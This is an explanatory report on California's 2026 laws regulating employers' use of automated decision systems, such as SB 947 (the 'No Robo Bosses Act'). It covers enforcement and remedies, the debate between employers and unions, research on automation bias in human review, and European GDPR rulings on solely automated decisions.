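In a lawsuit under SB 947, AB 1883 or AB 1331, officials can ask for "temporary or preliminary injunctive relief, including punitive damages." A court could, for example, order the warehouse in the earlier example to stop dismissing pickers over their scores until it assigns someone to check the scores. The wording is garbled because punitive damages are a payment, not a kind of injunction, but a court would probably treat them as a separate remedy. California law generally allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so an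 employer shouldn't owe them for honestly misunderstanding "primarily." Public employers don't have to pay them.

A dismissed picker might be able to get the job back. CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the Commissioner's remedies. SB 947 doesn't mention it, but the law refers to existing Labor Code procedures under which the Commissioner can order an employer to rehire someone and pay lost wages. The picker's claim would be strongest if the scores were wrong. If they were right and a proper check would have led to the same dismissal, the warehouse could argue that skipping the check did the picker no harm.

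Cal-WARN makes employers liable for back pay and penalties if they fail to give the 60-day notice required by section 1401(a), but SB 951 put its requirement to disclose details about automation in section 1401(d). An employer that gives timely notice but omits those details could argue that it complied with section 1401(a) and owes no penalty. Even if that argument failed, the penalty would be at most $30,000 (60 days at $500 a day), which a large company might prefer to publicly stating that software replaced its staff.

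### Who has to prove what?

In cases about sole reliance, corroboration or the use of faulty output, section 1526.1(c) of SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that the employer used an automated decision system. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with sections 1522 and 1524, the rules on corroboration and notice.

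Suppose the warehouse's records show that at 9:02 its software recommended dismissing the picker, and that the termination letter went out at 9:40. That should be enough to shift the burden to the warehouse. It could respond with the April warning and the shift leads' complaints about damaged goods, particularly if it can show that the manager read them before deciding. These reasons would be much less convincing if the manager wrote them down only after the investigation began.

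This rule helps because the employer has most of the evidence about how it made the decision, but someone still has to discover that the employer used software.

The second defense may be stricter than legislators intended. Suppose the warehouse checked the scores properly but forgot to send the notice. Read literally, the clause would leave the warehouse without a defense to a charge of failing to check the scores, because it could not show compliance with section 1524. A court would probably avoid that result and penalize only the missing notice.

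### Retaliation

SB 947 forbids an employer to dismiss, threaten, demote, suspend or otherwise discriminate against an employee for using rights under the law, alleging a violation or helping an investigation. A warehouse breaks this rule if, for example, it suspends a picker over low scores and then cuts the picker's shifts for asking for a description of the data. The text doesn't require the employee's allegation to be correct. But the burden-of-proof clause doesn't cover retaliation, so someone would have to prove why the warehouse cut the shifts.

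AB 1883 and AB 1331 don't ban retaliation, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. A call center agent who tells the Labor Commissioner that her employer has switched on an emotion-reading feature would therefore be protected. She could sue over retaliation, though she couldn't sue directly over the emotion reading.

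### Can employees sue?

Employees can't sue for damages under SB 947, AB 1883 or AB 1331. Early versions of SB 947 let them do so, but by the Senate's first vote on the bill in May, its floor analysis on CalMatters listed only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers. Senators later removed a similar right to sue from AB 1883.

Other descriptions of SB 947 also still include the deleted provisions. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* lists private suits as one of three ways to enforce the bill, which was true of an early version. The tracker GovBuddy wrongly says in its summary that workers can sue, though the signed text appears below it on the same page. The law firm Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026), published two days after the session closed, correctly lists only the Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers.

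A leftover clause in AB 1883 makes it less clear whether employees can sue. Section 1582(d)(2) lets "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" recover the penalty either as a statutory penalty paid to the employee or as a civil penalty, but not as both for the same violation. An employee could argue that the right to "recover" a penalty includes the right to sue for it.

That argument would probably fail. An earlier legislative analysis on CalMatters lists this clause separately from the private right of action, so the clause seems to have been meant to prevent double payment. Legislators then deleted the right to sue and left the clause in. California courts generally want clear evidence that the Legislature meant to let individuals sue, and this history suggests it did not.

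The state's rules on late wages use the same distinction. Employees can seek a statutory penalty through the Labor Commissioner's office or a civil penalty through the Private Attorneys General Act, but not both, as Ogletree Deakins' *California Legislature Declines to Create New Private Right of Action* (2026) explains. The California Legislature's *SB 310* (2026) would have let employees sue for the statutory penalty, but it failed in February 2026. Supporters would have had little need for the bill if the words "statutory penalty" already gave employees that right. AB 1883 probably works similarly, so an agent could ask the Commissioner for a penalty of up to $500, payable to the agent.

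The **Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA)**, a 2004 law, lets an employee sue for civil penalties that a state labor agency could have collected. The employee acts on behalf of the state and of coworkers who suffered the same violation. Before PAGA, employees often had no way to enforce a Labor Code penalty if the state didn't act, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*.

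PAGA probably covers SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331. All three are in the Labor Code, and the Commissioner can collect penalties under each. The text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2699* (2024) applies to any Labor Code provision with such a penalty, "notwithstanding any other provision of law." Legislators removed suits for damages but didn't exempt the new laws from PAGA. Employers will argue that legislators deliberately took enforcement away from employees, and the courts will have to settle the question after the laws take effect.

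Even if PAGA applies, it has important limits:

- Employees can't use it to sue over a missing notice, so SB 947's post-use notice and SB 951's automation details are both outside it.
- An employee must generally have suffered each alleged violation personally, within the past year.
- An employee can't sue if the state has already cited the employer for the same violation on the same facts.
- The state keeps 65% of the penalties, and the affected employees share 35%.
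- It doesn't apply to public employers, as the California Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (2024).

A picker who sued under PAGA might also have to prove that the warehouse relied primarily on the scores, because SB 947's burden-of-proof clause might not apply. The clause covers actions "brought pursuant to this part," meaning SB 947's part of the Labor Code, and PAGA is in another part.

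A picker could still sue for discrimination under FEHA. The Unfair Competition Law also lets people who have lost money sue over unlawful business practices, but they can win only injunctions and restitution. Restitution normally doesn't include wages an employee would have earned after being dismissed.

### What would 40 unlawful dismissals cost?

If the warehouse dismisses 40 pickers mainly because of their scores, without checking the scores or sending any notices, the penalty depends on what counts as a "violation," which SB 947 doesn't define. The penalty is $20,000 (40 × $500) if each dismissal counts as one violation, or $40,000 if the missing check and the missing notice count separately. The second reading seems better, because SB 947 imposes the two duties in different sections and an employer can breach one without the other.

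Under PAGA, the pickers could claim only for the missing checks, so the maximum penalty would normally be $20,000. The state would get $13,000 and the pickers would share $7,000, or $175 each. If the warehouse had taken all reasonable steps to comply before it received notice of the claim, PAGA would cap the penalty at 15%, or $3,000. If it took those steps within 60 days after the notice, the cap would be 30%, or $6,000. A winning employee's lawyer can recover fees from the employer, which may be the main reason anyone would bring such a case.

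Either way, these are small sums for a company large enough to dismiss 40 people. One $500 penalty is less than a week's pay at California's 2027 minimum wage, which Wilson Turner Kosmo gives as $17.40 an hour, or $696 for 40 hours. If the Commissioner or a court ordered back pay, it would cost the warehouse far more. Ten weeks' wages for 40 pickers at that rate is $278,400.

SB 947 could cost employers more when software breaks other labor laws, because section 1522(a) makes that a violation of SB 947 too. If a scheduling program left 200 employees without their required meal breaks, and each employee counted as one violation, SB 947 would add $100,000 to whatever the employer already owed. Soto Garcia, Turnbull and Rosevear warn in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2026) that software for scheduling, timekeeping and pay can repeat the same violation systematically while creating evidence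 that employees can use in PAGA cases. But a court can reduce PAGA penalties when the same conduct broke several provisions, so it might not award the full $100,000 on top of the penalties for missed breaks.

### Which employers are exempt?

SB 947 doesn't apply to employers and employees covered by a union contract that explicitly and clearly waives the law, sets wages and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management." A contract that predates SB 947 is unlikely to contain the waiver, so the two sides would have to negotiate one.

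SB 947 doesn't define "algorithmic management" or say how strong the protection must be. One union might insist on advance notice of new software and the right to challenge a score through its grievance procedure, while a weaker union might accept a promise that managers will "consider" employees' concerns. A court would have to decide whether that promise was enough. The waiver removes all of SB 947, including its bans on inferring protected status and on retaliation, although other laws on discrimination and retaliation would still apply.

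**Aircraft and defense work.** SB 947 also exempts some systems used to develop aircraft for US airspace, or products and services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. The employer must need the system to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. If a satellite manufacturer's military contract requires software that flags suspicious downloads, the company could suspend an engineer because of a flag without following SB 947. The exemption wouldn't cover a program that scores the same engineer's attendance, unless a federal rule or contract required that program too.

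AB 1883 and AB 1331 have similar exemptions. AB 1331 also lets employers use surveillance tools that any federal or state law requires, and it doesn't count smoke detectors or automatic weapon scanners as surveillance tools.

### Can one notice satisfy several laws?

An employer that complies with SB 947's notice rules doesn't have to follow "substantially similar" notice rules in other state laws on automated employment decisions. This exception leaves out enough that it will probably save employers little work for now.

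Businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must still give the advance notice the privacy agency requires. SB 947's notice comes with the decision, so one document would rarely meet both requirements. Cal-WARN requires a separate notice about the layoff itself, not the software used to choose who is laid off. A warehouse that uses software scores to choose 60 workers to lay off may owe them a privacy notice before the scoring, a Cal-WARN notice 60 days before the layoff and SB 947's post-use notice with the decision.

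SB 947 also preserves the state's rules on warehouse quotas. Those rules require large warehouse employers to describe their quotas to employees in writing. Employees who believe a quota kept them from taking breaks or working safely can also request their own work-speed data for the previous 90 days. A warehouse worker fired for scanning items too slowly might learn more from that data than from the description of data that SB 947 provides.

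Cities and counties can still give employees stronger protections, so an employer with sites in several cities could face different local rules. SB 947's exception for similar notices covers only state laws.

### Could the federal government override these laws?

Congress could override all four laws by statute, but a president can't do so by order alone. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous.

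Newsom signed the four laws the day after Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, according to Maxwell's *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Trump called an agreement they had made on AI safety "morally binding," but a moral commitment by companies doesn't displace a state statute.

The Justice Department would need a legal basis to challenge the laws, such as a conflict with a federal statute or an unconstitutional burden on interstate trade. Neither argument looks promising, because states have long regulated how employers treat employees, and these laws don't tell AI companies how to build their models. The exemptions for aircraft and defense work remove some of the most likely conflicts with federal requirements. If a court struck down one provision of SB 947, a severability clause would preserve whatever could work without that provision.

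A new ban from Congress would be a more serious threat, and its wording would determine which laws survived. The 2025 proposal named automated decision systems, so it would probably have blocked much of SB 947. AB 1883 would have been vulnerable too, because it applies only to tools that use AI. AB 1331 would have been safer, since it restricts bathroom surveillance with or without AI. The effect on SB 951 is harder to predict because the bill covers other automated technology as well as AI, and it regulates what employers disclose about layoffs rather than how they use the software.

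## What did employers and unions argue, and what supports their claims?

Employers said that SB 947 would raise costs, expose them to litigation over small errors and discourage tools that might reduce bias. Unions said that software was already getting people fired because of faulty data, speeding up work until people got hurt, and making unequal decisions that nobody could explain. Legislators addressed most of the employers' specific objections before the final votes. The unions showed that serious errors happen, but SB 947 would have helped few of the workers in their examples.

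The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against SB 947. Hospitals also opposed it through a coalition, according to the California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* (2026). The California Farm Bureau, local governments, Uber and Lyft objected too. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. At a Senate hearing (transcript on CalMatters), McNerney introduced witnesses from the federation and the Teamsters and said workers deserved "a real person using judgment and compassion making the final call."

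### Which of the employers' objections did legislators meet?

The Chamber coalition's fullest criticism is in an April 2026 analysis by the Senate labor committee, on CalMatters. It concerned a much stricter bill than the one Newsom signed:

| Employers' objection | What the signed law does |
|---|---|
| Employers must investigate whenever software "assists" with discipline or dismissal | Requires a human check only for primary reliance |
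| Workers could sue over any misstep | Leaves enforcement to officials, although PAGA may let employees seek penalties |
| Employers must disclose raw data, evidence from investigations and vendors' names | Requires only a description of the employee's own data |
| A ban on predicting behavior would outlaw fraud detection | Contains no general ban on prediction |
| Employers couldn't rely mainly on customer ratings | Contains no such rule |
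| Limits on using individual data to set pay are vague | Contains no such limits |
| The bill treats contractors like employees | Limits the main duties to employees |
| The bill covers businesses of every size | Still does |
| The bill duplicates state privacy regulations | Leaves those regulations in force alongside it |

The change from "assists" to "primarily relies" probably mattered most. The coalition had complained that an employer would have to investigate even if software informed only 1% of a decision. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association said a manufacturer with thousands of workers might use software for routine attendance flags, and its human resources staff would have to redo the software's work. The Senate privacy committee quoted this example in an analysis on CalMatters. McNerney agreed in April to limit the duty to cases where an employer primarily relies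 on software. A factory that fires people mainly over attendance flags must still check each case, but if it fires people this way often enough for the checks to be a burden, it also has many chances to fire someone by mistake.

Uber and Lyft argued that existing law already dealt with drivers who lose access to their apps. Proposition 22 requires an appeals process, and AB 1340, a 2025 law that lets rideshare drivers unionize, makes deactivation subject to bargaining. Removing contractors from the bill resolved most of this dispute. The Senate's final analysis, available on CalMatters, still listed Uber, Lyft and the Chamber as opponents on 26 August, five days after the last amendments.

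The same analysis quoted the coalition's warning that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation" for even the smallest employers. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff had answered in June that this criticism was stronger when workers could sue, and that they expected officials to pursue only the most egregious cases. The Assembly Appropriations Committee also thought the state's Department of Justice was unlikely to bring civil actions under the bill. Employers still have some reason to worry, because PAGA may apply and it is unclear how courts will interpret "primarily."

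The California Farm Bureau objected in *Farm Bureau-Opposed Employment Technology Bills Advance* (2026) that the bill would regulate many low-risk tools in common use. The definition of an automated decision system is broad, but the duties to check and notify apply only to discipline or dismissal, when the stakes for the employee are high.

After the final votes, the California Farm Bureau overstated what two companion bills would do. It said that AB 1883 severely restrained monitoring of productivity and worksite access, but the bill bans only AI that reads emotions or collects neural data. It also said that SB 951 imposed requirements like those for plant closings on job cuts allegedly related to technology, but the bill adds details to notices that employers already had to send.

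The Chamber coalition argued that SB 947 would discourage companies from developing tools that help combat bias. The legislative analyses quote no study or example from the coalition to support this. The Judiciary Committee's staff conceded that well-built software might be less biased than people, but replied that employers could keep using it if someone checked the result.

The staff also ran an experiment to show that AI can reproduce stereotypes. They asked ChatGPT to write a job application letter for a Latina attorney, and it suggested mentioning her pride in being the first in her family to graduate from college, though nobody had told it that she was. The staff called the experiment unscientific, and a letter from a general chatbot is weak evidence about a system that scores attendance. The coalition's worry has a firmer basis because SB 947's ban on inferring protected status might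 stop an employer from estimating employees' race to test a tool for bias.

Cities, counties and schools made two objections that legislators did not resolve. First, their union contracts already let employees appeal personnel decisions, so SB 947 would add a second process. This is only partly convincing, because an appeal after a dismissal doesn't replace a check before it. Second, although a contract can waive SB 947, the local governments feared that the conditions for a waiver would bring essential hospital systems into union negotiations.

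Their second objection was that nobody had given them specific examples of public employers misusing these tools. This was fair, because none of the workers' cases in the committee analyses is attributed to a public employer.

### What would SB 947 cost?

Employers repeatedly said that the bill would be expensive, but none of their arguments in the legislative analyses includes a cost estimate.

A rough calculation suggests the human checks would be cheap. If a manufacturer disciplines 200 people a year mainly because of attendance flags, and each check takes half an hour of a manager's time at $60 an hour, the checks would cost $6,000 a year. Setting up the process could cost more, since the company has to work out which of its programs the law covers, write a notice and probably pay a lawyer. A company with 20 employees might need almost as much legal advice as one with 2,000, which supports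 the coalition's argument about small employers.

The state did publish estimates. In May, the California Legislature (2026) expected the Department of Industrial Relations, which includes the Labor Commissioner's office, to spend at least millions of dollars a year. In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee gave more detail:

- **Labor Commissioner's office:** about $600,000 to the low millions of dollars a year, partly offset by penalties
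- **The state as an employer:** an unknown amount, probably above $150,000
- **Local governments:** probably significant, with no figure
- **Courts:** an unknown amount, at about $1,000 per hour of courtroom time

The Commissioner's office thought it might receive up to 4,000 complaints a year. It estimated that investigating 285 additional cases a year, about 7% of that maximum, would cost about $5.1 million, or roughly $17,900 per case. At $500 per violation, the office would have to prove 36 violations in an average case to recover that cost from penalties.

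These estimates probably overstate the cost of the signed law. The committee based them on the stricter July draft, and the final analyses repeated the old figures after the August amendments.

### How common is automated management?

Supporters cited two surveys that appear in the Assembly labor committee's June analysis, posted on CalMatters. The analysis doesn't include either survey's sample size or recruitment method. Both surveys' figures are for the United States or for managers generally, not for California.

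A 2024 national survey by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, found that 40% of workers experienced some form of automated task management. The share was 63% among Black workers, 52% among Latino workers and 35% among white workers.

The 28-point gap between Black and white workers is probably real. Even if only 120 respondents were Black, a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. But the figures don't show why the gap exists. Black and Latino workers may more often hold jobs, such as warehouse work, in which software assigns tasks.

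The survey is also weak evidence about dismissals. An app that tells a driver which package to deliver next automates task management, but it may have no role in firing anyone. The true share could also be higher than the survey found, because some workers may not realize that software scores them. McNerney cited the survey alongside an argument that predicting employees' behavior leads to discrimination, which is a different practice from assigning tasks.

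In the second survey, published in 2025 by the résumé-writing website ResumeBuilder, 60% of managers reported using AI for critical decisions about workers, including raises, dismissals and layoffs. Of those managers, 20% let AI make final decisions without human input. That is 12% of all the managers surveyed, a much smaller share than a reader might infer from the federation's letter.

This survey deserves less trust than the first. ResumeBuilder benefits from the publicity that striking numbers attract, and its own headline gave the share of managers who used AI to decide on promotions and firings as half, not 60%. The 60% presumably includes managers who used AI only for other decisions. The figures also count managers rather than decisions, so they don't show how many people lost a job without any human involvement. A manager who let AI decide the size of one raise could count toward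 the 20%. If managers were only asking a general chatbot for advice, SB 947 might not cover the tool.

The surveys therefore support the claim that software often helps manage people. They don't establish how often it fires them.

### Would SB 947 have helped the workers in the examples?

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said in a press release that automated systems had made troubling errors, "including people being mistakenly fired from their job." The best-known example is Mr. Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles who was locked out. According to a 2018 BBC article that the Senate privacy committee quoted, two people escorted him from the building, and neither his manager nor the director could stop them.

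Diallo's original manager, who had recently been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system then classed Diallo as a former employee and automatically sent out orders to remove his access. The manager's omission led to the data error that the Assembly's analyses blamed.

SB 947 might not have protected Diallo. It is unclear whether such a program is an automated decision system. He was also eight months into a three-year contract and had come through a recruiter, so he would first have had to show that he was an employee of the company or of a staffing agency. If he was an employee and the law covered the program, the company could not have dismissed him automatically.

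A human reviewer who looked only at the system's record could still have confirmed the mistake, because the record showed that his contract had lapsed. A phone call to his current boss would have exposed the error, and the July draft would have made that call more likely by requiring an independent investigation.

SB 947 would not have helped the Uber Eats driver, because he worked in Britain. Even an employee in California might have no claim, because software that checks someone's face before letting them use an app could count as an identity and access management tool, which SB 947 excludes.

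The committee analyses also stated as fact the driver's allegation that Uber Eats had used "ethnically-biased" facial recognition. The case ended in a settlement, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased.

The third example, about pay, comes from a 2024 report by Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank. The Senate privacy committee quoted the report about a nursing assistant in Pennsylvania who found shifts through an app called ShiftKey. Wells and Ustek Spilda wrote that a gig nursing app could pay two nurses different amounts for work at the same hospital at the same hour, and that such apps "may" set a nurse's pay according to what she accepted before or how much debt she has. This is good evidence that nurses don't know how the apps set their pay, but weaker evidence of which data the apps use.

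SB 947 does not address such pay differences, and many nurses who use these apps are contractors anyway. An early version would have restricted the use of individual data to set pay, but legislators had removed that provision by mid-June. The Assembly's August analysis still used the nurses as an example.

Two lesser-known cases have similar problems. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis on CalMatters, one company's delivery vans had AI cameras that penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. Losing a bonus is probably not discipline unless the company meant it as a punishment. The federation also described drivers for Amazon Flex, a delivery app, who could lose their work after delays caused by traffic or a locked gate. These drivers are contractors, so the August amendments excluded them.

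### Speed, injuries and discrimination

The federation argued that algorithms can cause exhaustion and injury by making people work faster. It said quotas in Amazon warehouses had forced workers to skip bathroom breaks and ignore safety measures, but the passages in the committee analyses include no injury figures.

SB 947 doesn't limit how fast anyone must work. A 2021 law, AB 701, already forbids warehouse quotas that prevent employees from taking breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety laws, and forbids punishing employees for missing such quotas. SB 947's human check adds little to these protections, because an accurate speed score would pass the check even if the required pace was dangerous.

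The evidence on discrimination was better, but much of it concerned hiring, where SB 947 requires no notice or human review. The Assembly privacy committee described a system that Amazon tested and abandoned in 2015 because it excluded women. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The committee also described how a hiring tool consistently gave the journalist Hilke Schellmann high scores when she read an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

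The committee's other main source was a 2023 study by Angelina Wang and colleagues, who examined 47 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do. They concluded that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits. That conclusion supported SB 947's proposed ban on using predictions of workers' behavior for employment decisions. Legislators removed the ban from the bill in August.

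Employers had opposed that ban because banks use predictive software to detect fraud, including by their own staff. The federation responded by citing Teramind, whose software, it said, can flag employees as likely thieves because of their debts or spending habits. Under the signed law, a bank can still use such a program, but someone must corroborate the decision before the bank suspends a teller mainly because of a flag. The reviewer might confirm that the teller has $30,000 of debt, but that wouldn't show theft.

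## Does human review catch a system's mistakes?

Human review sometimes catches a system's mistakes, but people tend to go along with software even when it is wrong, and SB 947 does little to counteract that. The law permits a careful review by someone who knows the employee and looks for outside evidence, but it also permits the manager who wants the dismissal to take a quick look at the data behind the score. A similar rule has applied in Europe since 2018, and an appeal court there has rejected a company's human reviews because the company couldn't show they were more than symbolic.

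**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can make people follow a system's bad advice and miss problems the system doesn't flag. SB 947's check can catch only bad advice, because the reviewer sees only employees the employer already plans to discipline or dismiss. In the warehouse example, a reviewer who reads "recommend dismissal" before opening the badge log may take nine late arrivals as confirmation and never ask whether a supervisor approved them.

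### An experiment with biased recommendations

A 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this tendency in hiring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were equally qualified and from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

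Participants chose first without help and then with simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some racially biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed its direction. The severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the estimates for the better-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored white candidates | How often participants did |
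|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants corrected a little of the severe bias and essentially none of the moderate bias. Wilson told the trade publication HR Dive that people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious."

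Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for the better-paid jobs, this group's chance of picking mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The experiment is limited because its four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The results show that a recommendation can decide between equally qualified candidates, which is less alarming than an employer firing a good employee because a program recommended it. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we don't know how many participants would have caught a glaring error. However, the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which someone picked that candidate, treating the choice as a sign of inattention, even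 though real reviewers can be inattentive too.

### When does review work better?

Expertise seems to help reviewers catch a system's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Studies of specialists doing such tasks that did find automation bias had much weaker evidence for it.

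This is encouraging for SB 947, because a supervisor who reviews a dismissal usually knows the job. But the survey's explanation was that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly, and a manager who already wants to dismiss the picker may have an incentive not to check it properly.

Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work, or when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. Under SB 947, agreeing with a low score will usually be easier than rejecting it, because a reviewer who rejects it has to explain why, and someone may then have to make a new case for the dismissal.

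Reviewers may catch more mistakes if they form their own view before they see the software's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, defined as abandoning a first answer to follow incorrect advice, was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

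Those rates look low next to the hiring results, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. A warehouse could use the same method with little extra work by giving a second manager the picker's file without the scores and asking what that manager would do.

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested people who made parole decisions with AI recommendations, and found that explanations addressing fairness made their decisions fairer. But in earlier research that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, explanations didn't always reduce over-reliance, and the effect often depended on the type of explanation. SB 947 doesn't entitle the reviewer to any explanation of how the software reached its score.

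There is little evidence that training reviewers helps. In the hiring experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before seeing any résumés were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the recommendations in the hiring experiment strongly swayed even people who thought poorly of them.

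Authority to overrule the system also matters, because a reviewer who spots an error can't prevent a dismissal without it. Diallo's manager and director knew that something had gone wrong but couldn't keep him in the building.

These experiments concern hiring, data labeling, identification and parole, so they are only indirect evidence about dismissals. A manager who has worked with someone for two years may be more likely to question a bad score than a reviewer who spends a minute on a stranger's résumé. A manager with 200 workers on three shifts would probably act more like the résumé reviewer.

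### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a ban much like SB 947's. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule applies to much more than dismissals. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, and contractors can invoke the rule too.

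Article 22 also has exceptions that SB 947 lacks. A company can fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. SB 947 doesn't give the employee a hearing.

**The SCHUFA ruling.** SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman the court called OQ, the lender refused her a loan. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

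The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that the result depended on this factual finding, so producing a score that banks often disregarded might not count as an automated decision.

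The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SB 947 leaves a similar gap because its duties fall on employers, and an employer that buys scores from a vendor may be unable to tell a dismissed picker much more than which data went into the score.

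Unlike SCHUFA, Uber claimed in court that its own staff reviewed its software's assessments. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 in three cases that London drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber replied that its software made only the first assessment and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to examine other facts.

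The court still found that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced them, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, Uber failed to show that the team's work in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act." The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, so real human involvement was plausible. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, noted that the appeal court had overturned the lower court's view of the reviews.

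*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarizes the European guidelines, which say that human involvement must be meaningful and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš criticized the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. SB 947's rule on primary reliance covers many such cases, but the employee gets a description of data instead of an explanation.

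In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of about €825 million against Uber for similar conduct, the automatic closure of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Accounts were closed temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

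### What do the European cases suggest for California?

European rulings don't bind California courts, but SB 947 also uses the word "solely" and raises the same question about nominal approvals. The Amsterdam case supports the view that a manager who clicks "approve" after reading only the recommendation has relied solely on the system.

An employer could reasonably respond that SB 947 refers to the California privacy agency's regulations but omits the agency's test for human involvement, which is close to the European one. A court might infer that legislators wanted a lower standard, though probably not one that a bare click would satisfy.

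In the Amsterdam case, Uber had reviewers and written protocols, but it couldn't show what the reviewers had contributed. A California employer could lose in the same way, because it will often bear the burden of proof. Notes showing that Uber's staff had checked each flag against trip records might have satisfied SB 947's duty to corroborate, even if the staff hadn't spoken to any driver.

SCHUFA is more useful for interpreting "primarily." It suggests looking at what an employer usually does with the scores, as well as what a manager says about one case. If a warehouse dismisses 97 of the 100 pickers its software flags, and almost nobody else, the software is probably the main basis for the dismissals.

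A high approval rate doesn't always mean careless review, though, because accurate software can also produce one. If 90 of the 100 recommendations were justified, a perfect reviewer would approve 90, only ten fewer than someone who approved everything. An investigator would learn more from the ten bad recommendations. If the reviewer approved all ten, and each approval took 20 seconds according to the log, the employer will struggle to prove that anyone checked.

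### How well does SB 947 guard against automation bias?

SB 947's best safeguard is that it bans employers from using an output they can't corroborate. A reviewer who doubts an output doesn't have to prove it wrong, which should make it easier to disagree, at least for a reviewer who takes the job seriously.

The law also lets reviewers use evidence from outside the system, but the signed text on CalMatters doesn't require them to. Outside evidence is the part of the check most likely to expose a serious mistake, because a shift lead may know something that isn't in the system's data. A reviewer who sees only the scan records can't tell that a faulty scanner produced the low counts.

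The instruction to "corroborate" may make this worse because corroborating means looking for support, which a long personnel file will usually contain. An instruction to investigate, like the one legislators removed in August, would have been more neutral.

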